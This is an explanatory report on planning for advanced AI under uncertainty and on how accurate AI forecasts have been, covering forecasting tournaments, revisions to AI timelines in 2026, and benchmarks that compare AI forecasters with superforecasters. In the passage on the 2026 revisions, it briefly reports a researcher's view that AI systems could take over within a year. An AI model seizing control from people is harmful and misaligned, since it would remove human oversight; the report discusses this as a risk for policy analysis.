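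The answer depends on which futures the analysts include. Suppose they add one in which progress is so fast that the second stage comes too late, and the three policies cost 40, 15 and 30. The worst regret from preparing in stages rises to 15, and preparing fully becomes the best choice. The rule gives this result whether the extra future has a 40% chance or a one-in-a-million chance, so the analysts still have to judge whether it is likely enough to include. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether robust planning appeals to people because of the probabilities it is supposed to do without. They also question why anyone should settle for a plan that does well enough in many futures instead of looking for the best one.

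Analysts can use probabilities where they have good ones. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 versions of the models that link the climate and the economy. The researchers used probabilities to average over uncertain quantities within each version. They had no good basis for assigning probabilities to the versions themselves, so there they looked for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. As the title indicates, this favoured faster cuts in emissions, so a robust policy is not always a cautious compromise.

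Preparing in stages also depends on officials noticing fast progress in time. If they notice late and the cost rises from 11 to 17, the worst regret becomes 9, and they would have done better to prepare fully at the start.

Lempert and colleagues describe an example in which monitoring made a large difference. RAND tested a Southern California water agency's long-range plan in 200 simulated cases. In nearly 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Costs were high when less rain fell, less of it reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. RAND then tested a version that kept the plan's first steps but had the agency check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too wide. The number of high-cost cases fell to about 30. The agency adopted this version with extra recycling and storage,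 which reduced the number to 25.

These are counts of simulated cases, not probabilities, and they come from a model of a fairly well-understood system. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will affect society. An AI policy also needs much more frequent checks, because METR's time horizons would double about 17 times in five years at their latest rate.

The method can also show which facts are worth finding out. When Congress debated federal terrorism insurance in 2007, RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of a very large attack and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would cover. Two government bodies had assumed that Congress would cover none of these losses, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption would have reversed that conclusion.

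### What early preparation costs

Many people argue that governments should prepare for advanced AI to arrive soon because being unprepared would be much worse than being early. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, dangerous systems could come into use without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started in the 2020s will still have trained staff and working test facilities.

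Sarma and colleagues also set out the objections. Money spent on remote dangers can't be spent on present ones. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open models and block defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread thinly and nobody can count the inventions never pursued. The argument for preparing can also justify almost any expense. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a measure that lowered its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10 billion, but nobody could check whether the probability had fallen.

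The cost of preparing too early depends on what the government buys. Suppose a defence costs $4 billion to build and $400 million a year to maintain. At a 4% discount rate, building it ten years too soon costs about $4.5 billion more than building it just in time, mostly because of the upkeep. A set of AI tests might be obsolete long before the ten years are up, but secure hospital networks and better disease surveillance would be useful the whole time, even if AI stopped improving.

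Testing capacity is worth having early despite its short life, because it is cheap. IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, and ten years at that level would cost less than a tenth of the damage in the earlier example of an unprepared country. Restrictions on companies need stronger evidence than testing capacity does, and IFP's criteria for near-term measures reflect this difference. The criteria include targeting serious and irreversible harms, interfering as little as possible with the spread of existing AI, and bringing some benefit even if the risks turn out to be low.

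### When to reconsider

An adaptive policy needs agreed triggers for review. Sarma and colleagues propose reviewing policy when AI can complete several-week software projects. If METR's latest trend for public models continues, those models will reach three-week projects in less than six months, so officials who favor this trigger should already be discussing what they would do when it is met.

Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks whose makers expected them to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to specify a threshold in advance, dispute its importance when a system crosses it, and cannot foresee the circumstances in which they will have to respond. A more realistic trigger would require a review by a fixed date,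 with a named official in charge.

Mengesha would go further and have companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans with a public registry. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Organisations might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. The registry could then reveal gaps, such as two companies that each expect the other to warn hospitals. IFP similarly wants thresholds for automated AI research, beyond which the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI.

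Badly chosen triggers can do harm, because false alarms make people ignore the next warning and missed alarms let damage build up. If an indicator gives a false alarm in 5% of quarterly readings, and the errors are independent, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over three years. Waiting for two alarms in a row would prevent nearly all of these, but it would add a three-month delay, and time horizons would almost double in those months. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to contribute together to avert a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Better information about where the danger lies may therefore make people more willing to prepare.

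The advocates of readiness accept much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their project for comparing AI agents into an early warning system, which would report when agents become capable enough to have large effects in a particular field. They call this awareness of the present, as opposed to prediction. Sarma and colleagues, who are more favourable to forecasting, argue that it is useful partly because it tells officials what to watch and when to revisit a policy. The two camps therefore disagree more about which kind of information to fund than about whether to fund it. Measurements of the present are enough when officials can respond quickly. But if a country needs two years to expand its vaccine factories, it has to start before the measurements show a threat, which requires a forecast.

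## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

The accuracy of AI forecasts has depended heavily on the subject. Since 2019, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. On other questions, including some about computing power, they have expected too much. Officials should know how large these errors have been, because some decisions, such as starting to build a vaccine factory two years before the country needs it, have to rely on forecasts.

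### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In 2019 the funder now called Coefficient Giving commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but this could have been due to chance.

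Some of those overestimates are weak evidence about AI. Several compute questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run simulations, and the number of new papers in any six months depends on conference deadlines. The forecasts were also poor overall. Under the scoring rule Prieto used, a forecaster who treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely would score zero. The tournament's forecasts averaged 0.7, and about 30% of them scored below zero. The average for all such questions on Metaculus was 2.2.

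In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks a year ahead. They expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best model reached about 50%. They also underestimated progress on the knowledge test MMLU, but overestimated it on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate interference.

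### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a comparison between experts and superforecasters. Its 169 participants made their last changes on October 31, 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems then achieved:

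| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If a group's expectations are right on average, results will be above its middle estimate about as often as below it, and the probabilities it gave to results at least as good as the actual ones should average about 50% over many questions. Both groups' averages were far below 50%, and the superforecasters' average was lower than the experts'.

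AI experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did in the tournament, but the results can't show how much of that advantage came from knowledge and how much from enthusiasm for their own subject. In both AI and climate, experts expected more of their technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

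Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no expertise: assume that nothing will change, or assume that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

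### Forecasts made since 2024

Forecasters who had seen ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts by several groups, and Todd's own, with about 18 months of progress. Todd sits on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

| Who forecast | What they expected | What happened |
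|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October |
| Todd, on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
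| Most forecasters, on the time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters, on the share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. This ranking is one informed person's judgement, since the groups did not all answer the same questions and Todd chose which forecasts to discuss. He does report his own misses, such as having given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by December 2027.

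The mathematics forecast came from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Long-range forecasts from earlier surveys in the same series were unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

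LEAP's worst known miss was on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro. The panel forecast a score of 33% for 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed, an apparent error of five years. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 hard problems. With so few problems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The top four models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total.

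The wording of the question also favoured a high answer, because it counted the best result on any of several small problem sets, so a lucky result could raise the answer. The benchmark's problems change over time, and the institute explained that the final answer would be at least 33% even if models did worse on later sets. Careful forecasters should have allowed for this. Even so, the forecasts were clearly too low. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, above his own forecast of 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above the average forecast.

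### Where forecasters expected too much

The best-known example of excessive expectations is the AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026, two of its creators compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and raised this to about 75% after more data came in by July. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. But the scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

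Todd regards AI 2027 as one of the most accurate forecasts available, and it compares well with a survey that was off by decades. But a scenario in which progress is a third too fast can also mislead officials, particularly if they adopt permanent rules to meet a deadline that then passes.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August, but the best model had reached only about two hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual. About six months later, METR estimated a horizon of around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so the August result would have been a poor reason for officials to relax.

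The evidence so far is mixed on whether forecasts of AI adoption are too high. One might most expect overestimates here, since organisations change slowly, but forecasters slightly underestimated AI's use at work, and most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Kokotajlo's 2021 account of the following five years, by contrast, was much more accurate about the technology than about its effects on society.

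*The knowability of the future*, published in *PNAS* in October 2026 by a Tel Aviv University team led by Michael Gilead, examined a million resolved forecasts on twelve subjects from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts were well calibrated overall. But according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving technology in general, as well as military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the chances of events connected with elections.

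This is probably compatible with the benchmark record. Many technology questions are about whether something will happen by a deadline, and products are often late, whereas benchmark questions are about how high a score will go. Forecasters could easily be too optimistic about when a product will launch and too pessimistic about what it will be able to do. Officials therefore should not raise every AI forecast just because the benchmark forecasts were too low.

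Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, writes of the study's overall calibration, "Can't beat that." Well-calibrated forecasts can still improve by better separating events that will happen from those that won't. The platforms were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a question's life, as NEWSru.co.il reports, and later forecasts improved mainly because participants got better at making this distinction.

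### Correcting a steady bias

A forecaster who is always too low is much more useful than one who is equally far off in unpredictable directions, because users can correct the first one's numbers. The average squared error has two parts:

Average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose one panel's forecasts of benchmark scores are 20 points too low on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 5. Its average squared error is 400 + 25 = 425, and adding 20 points to every forecast would reduce this to 25. Another panel's errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 20. Its average squared error is 400, which is slightly lower than the first panel's before the adjustment, but no such adjustment would reduce it.

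With enough resolved questions, analysts can make this kind of correction for each subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket need different corrections depending on the subject and the time left. Political prices are too close to 50%. If past events priced at 70% happened 80% of the time, for example, an official could read the next 70% as 80%. A five-term formula accounted for 87.3% of the differences in calibration between groups of Kalshi contracts, and 71.5% when the researchers tested it on groups they had left out. Large political trades on Kalshi were associated with prices even closer to 50%, but this pattern was weaker and less reliable on Polymarket, so a correction for one platform may not suit another.

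Nobody has nearly as many resolved questions about AI capability. Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the old trend. He also misread gains in benchmark scores. When most questions are still too hard for the best model, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who adds two points a year will predict 8% after two more years, while one who doubles the score each year will predict 16%.

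Forecasters can easily correct both errors by starting from the recent trend on a suitable scale and departing from it only with a reason. The trend rule did well in the 2022 tournament, which supports this approach. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected these mistakes at the end of 2025, though few of those forecasts have resolved so far.

Revisions to a forecast can reveal bias before the outcome is known. A forecaster who expects to move a predicted date earlier next year should move it now, so a well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should not usually go in the same direction. Dates should also drift slightly later in years when nothing happens. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. This suggests that the original dates were too late, although real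 surprises, such as ChatGPT, account for some of the movement.

### When many questions amount to one

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI progress at least as fast as what occurred on four questions, and experts gave 24.6%. If the four results were independent, they would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' accuracy. Forecasters with accurate expectations would average 9.7% or less only about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25.

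But the results were not independent. The same advances in language models improved scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and probably helped at the olympiad too. If the four results were perfectly correlated, they would count as only one result, and accurate forecasters would do as badly as the superforecasters about one time in ten, and as badly as the experts one time in four. The actual correlation is somewhere between zero and perfect. Both groups were still likely too pessimistic, but it is much less certain that the experts were more skilled.

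A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that a correlated set is worth:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the correlation between the errors on any two of them. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions give about as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand give no more than two would. Adding benchmarks to a survey therefore does little to show who forecasts AI well. It would help more to score the same people over several years, including at least one in which progress slowed, and to ask about subjects that do not depend on the same models.

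The formula also applies to the general claim that forecasters underestimate AI. MATH and MMLU appeared in both Steinhardt's forecasts and the 2022 tournament, and most of the later surprises came after AI companies had turned to reasoning models, so the record contains perhaps two or three separate surprises rather than dozens. That is enough reason to lean towards faster progress on benchmarks, but not to apply a precise correction to next year's forecasts.

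### From short range to long range

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on each of the long-term risks. Governments would like to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, but these results don't support doing so.

This null result is weak evidence because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, and random error makes real correlations look weaker. For example, if skill explained only a quarter of the variance in participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and a view about long-term risk would appear as about 0.2.

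Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to longer ranges, partly because errors in a growth rate compound. Someone who thinks time horizons double every seven months, when they really double every 3.6, will be too low by a factor of about 1.75 after six months and about 270 after five years. The two ranges also require different skills. Assuming that the trend will continue usually works well over a few months, but a forecast for 2035 depends on whether something will break the trend, such as a shortage of chips or the automation of research. People who are good at short-range questions get little practice at judging that.

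In the 2019 tournament, accuracy was no worse on questions with longer horizons. But Prieto compared questions that resolved within a year with ones that took about two, so he could not have detected a decline in accuracy at five or ten years.

Other questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to link short-range questions to long-range ones. It brought together 22 people in two groups, one worried about AI, which put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and one sceptical, which put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their views. If their views do change as they expected, short-range results could help settle a long-range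 argument, even if they don't show who the best long-range forecasters are.

### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August the forecasts moved only slightly earlier. METR then reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

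In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their dates forward sharply. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. The update also puts the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

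They start from METR's tentative guess that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, which implies that AI multiplies the company's speed by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). Less than three months earlier, the group's own model had put the probability of such a large effect by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

When something so unlikely seems to happen, either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR's finding is five times as likely if AI's effect really is that large as if it isn't. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4% should then raise it only to about 17%. Reaching 50% would take evidence 24 times as likely. The forecasters evidently trusted their model much less than that, and with good reason. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had described "huge weaknesses" in the model's original method, which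 relied on time horizons. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or how much faster than exponentially time horizons will grow.

Besides the model, the November update uses several simple extrapolations, which give dates from 2027 to mid-2028. To match the model to METR's findings, the group kept only the simulated futures in which AI's effect reached 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher was then February 2027. When the group also required an effect of 1.2 in May, the dates were later.

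The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it seems, because several rely on Anthropic's own data and all of them extend a recent burst of progress. The starting figure is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were only 1.3x. If AI accounted for 80% of that, its effect would be about 1.2x, which would hardly have justified such a large revision. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors but doubted that any would overturn their main conclusions. They also tried to work out what had gone wrong with their earlier model but reached no firm answer.

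Others revised their forecasts at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI systems taking over within a year. It also notes that many people remain sceptical. Officials should not count each revision as separate evidence, because most of them respond to the same METR report. Public money would be best spent here on repeating METR's study at other companies, which could confirm or weaken all these revisions at once.

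### Checking the models behind the dates

Models of AI timelines use measurements to predict dates, and they have had far too little independent checking given their influence. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge the main assumptions, show openly how the results change with the inputs, and compare predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in. They would spread this work across universities, nonprofits and governments so that it does not depend on one institution.

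The first step is to replicate the forecast. One team would run the original code with the original inputs to see whether it produces the published dates. Another would write its own version from the published description, without looking at the code. If the two versions disagree, either the code contains a mistake or the description leaves something out.

Reviewers would then vary the inputs. Even a very simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the best public models have a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, and an automated coder needs a horizon of either one month of work (about 167 hours) or ten years (about 20,000 hours). The date of its arrival would be:

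| Required time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| Ten years of work | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |

Changing the threshold moves the date by two to four years, and no measurement supports one threshold over the other. Officials can't see this when a model reports only a single median, but a table like this one shows them which assumption to ask about.

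The next test is to give the model only the data available at some earlier date, such as the end of 2023, and compare its predictions with what followed. Reviewers should run the no-change and trend rules on the same data, because a model's added complexity isn't justified if it predicts no better than a straight line. People who built a model in 2026 already knew what happened in 2024 and may have chosen assumptions that fit, so they should also publish dated predictions for the next six to 24 months.

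Someone other than the forecasters should then grade the forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for publicly grading their own scenario, AI 2027, but they had to choose how to combine dozens of predictions. Averaging over categories put progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explained why they preferred the lower figures, and may well be right. If an independent grader had chosen the method before seeing the results, readers would not have had to decide which figures to use.

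Adversarial review means paying people who doubt a model to find the most plausible change that would move its forecast dates by several years. The model's developers would reply in public, and both sides would name a measurement that could settle the disagreement within a year or two. For the AI Futures Project's model, this could be another estimate, made at a different company, of how much AI speeds up research. The project already asks readers to point out mistakes, but volunteers tend to check the parts that interest them, so a government that plans around such a model should pay someone to check the rest.

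## Whether AI systems can take over forecasting

The basic fees of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, could reach about $870,000 a year, or roughly $13,000 a question. An AI system can answer a question for a few dollars. If its answers are as good as the panel's, a government could keep a much smaller panel and spend the savings on tests, data or preparation.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a commercial AI forecaster from FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes, and for $8, the system gave a forecast of 7% and cited 212 sources. Alexander later noted that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. A rival AI system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The accuracy of these forecasts won't be known until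 2040.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that takes them through a series of steps. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the system from Cassi AI, which was at the top of its leaderboard in July 2026:

1. A model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. The program retrieves documents and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date.
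3. Several models each make a forecast.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Breaking up the question makes it harder to overlook a necessary step. FutureSearch's answer about colds depended on several steps all succeeding. If, for example, new treatments have a 40% chance of working, a 50% chance of then reaching the market in time, and a 35% chance of enough people then using them, the chance of all three is 7%. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

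AI forecasters' main advantage over people is that they research faster. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people, a view he has publicly changed. He also says AI forecasters can't open some web pages and sometimes misapply probability or are too confident.

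### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks the organisers release 1,000 questions that nobody can yet answer, and developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program uses public datasets to generate the others, which concern dates from a week to ten years ahead. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

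In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model. They were still ahead in October 2025, when *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

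Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores on ForecastBench's index, where 100 means perfect foresight and 50 means answering 50% to every question. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097. Both people and AI systems are therefore far from perfect.

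The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones in 2026, so the organisers have to adjust for difficulty. They compare the two sets through forecasters who answered both, or through a chain of forecasters whose rounds overlapped. Suppose an older model has a Brier score of 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.12 on the 2026 ones. The newer questions appear easier by 0.03, so a new system that scores 0.10 on them would get an adjusted score of 0.13. But the older model's knowledge would be two years out of date by 2026. If this made it less accurate, the new questions would seem harder than they were and the new system would look better than it was. The institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

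Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises several other objections in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their usual method. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. The benchmark's original design rewarded copying, because it scored unresolved market questions against the latest market price. Officials' own questions usually have no market price for an AI system to copy.

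Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that developers enter new systems every two weeks, so one of them will eventually beat the superforecasters by luck. Good Judgment's business is at stake, but most of its objections are sound. ForecastBench is a weak basis for claiming that AI systems equal a superforecaster team at its best, but the evidence that they have improved a great deal still stands, because the institute measured them in the same way throughout.

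### Ten bots against ten professionals

In Metaculus's FutureEval test, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the outdated comparison. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, which had 173 AI forecasters, or bots, and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus compared them with a team of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that no bot was chosen for lucky forecasts on those 99. The professionals had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. The professionals could also see and discuss one another's forecasts, which partly answers Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone.

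Metaculus combines each team's forecasts and compares the probabilities they gave to what happened:

Bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table shows what each average score would mean on a question where the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% probability.

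| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability, if the professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap of 0.26 points. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by luck in 93.5% of such seasons. The p-value is not the probability that the teams are equally good.

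A test can also miss a real difference because it has too few questions. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the summer score from about −6.6 to 6.1. When the professionals gave a 70% probability to what happened, the bots' typical probability could have been anywhere from 66% to 74%. To show that two teams are practically equal, the organisers would have to decide in advance how big a difference matters, then ask enough questions for the whole interval to fall inside that limit. Halving the interval takes about four times as many questions.

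The same caution applies to ForecastBench, where the p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI, about 0.15 for xAI and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. The bots' improvement since 2025 is much more certain than their equality with human forecasters. Their interval ran from −28.63 to −11.41 in Q2 2025 and from −4.87 to 2.37 in spring 2026, so the two don't overlap.

The best human forecasters still outperform any single bot. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to a team doesn't help beyond a certain point. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 because the weak ones worsened the combined forecast.

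For most government purposes, bots don't have to match human forecasters exactly, because many officials would accept forecasts that score a few points worse if they came in minutes at a small fraction of the price. It matters more whether these results apply to the forecasts that governments need.

### Why past questions make poor tests

Testing an AI forecaster on questions that have already resolved is quick, but the answers can leak in three ways. The simplest is through training data. A model trained on text from 2026 may remember who won an election in 2025. Telling the model to ignore what it knows about the outcome does not solve this, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge dates from after the event.

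Search is the second way a system can learn the outcome of a past event it is being tested on. A tester can restrict results to pages published before a certain date, but websites often change old pages or give them the wrong date. An article from before an election may now have a sidebar that names the winner.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) discusses how the choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a tester in 2026 uses only resolved questions, including one about whether something will happen by 2030. That question can be resolved already only if the event has happened, so a model could correctly answer yes without knowing anything about the subject.

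ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid all three leaks because their questions are about future events. Officials considering a commercial forecaster should ask for its results in live tests like these and give much less weight to its record on old questions.

### What remains unproven

Most of the resolved questions in both tests are short-range and cover what will happen rather than what a policy would change. Alexander described the remaining problems in November after talking to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some other event happens. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. A better test was due in a few months.

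AI could eventually make it practical to separate a policy's effect from other causes. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel to forecast, but an AI system could forecast them all for about $8,200, at $8 each. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

The Forecasting Research Institute tests such forecasts in simulations because the real world shows the result of only one policy. For *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran two computer games and a disease model partway, gave 24 AI models a written report on the situation, and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each simulation, usually 1,000 times, to find the true probabilities.

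In the strategy game Freeciv, researchers told the models one fact about the future and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models usually revised in the right direction but by the wrong amount. On average, the forecasts became no more accurate. The models did better at predicting how a vaccination campaign would affect an epidemic, and all 23 compared beat a rule that ignored the vaccine. But without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations. An official who already has a good model of a problem should therefore use it, or give its results to the AI forecaster.

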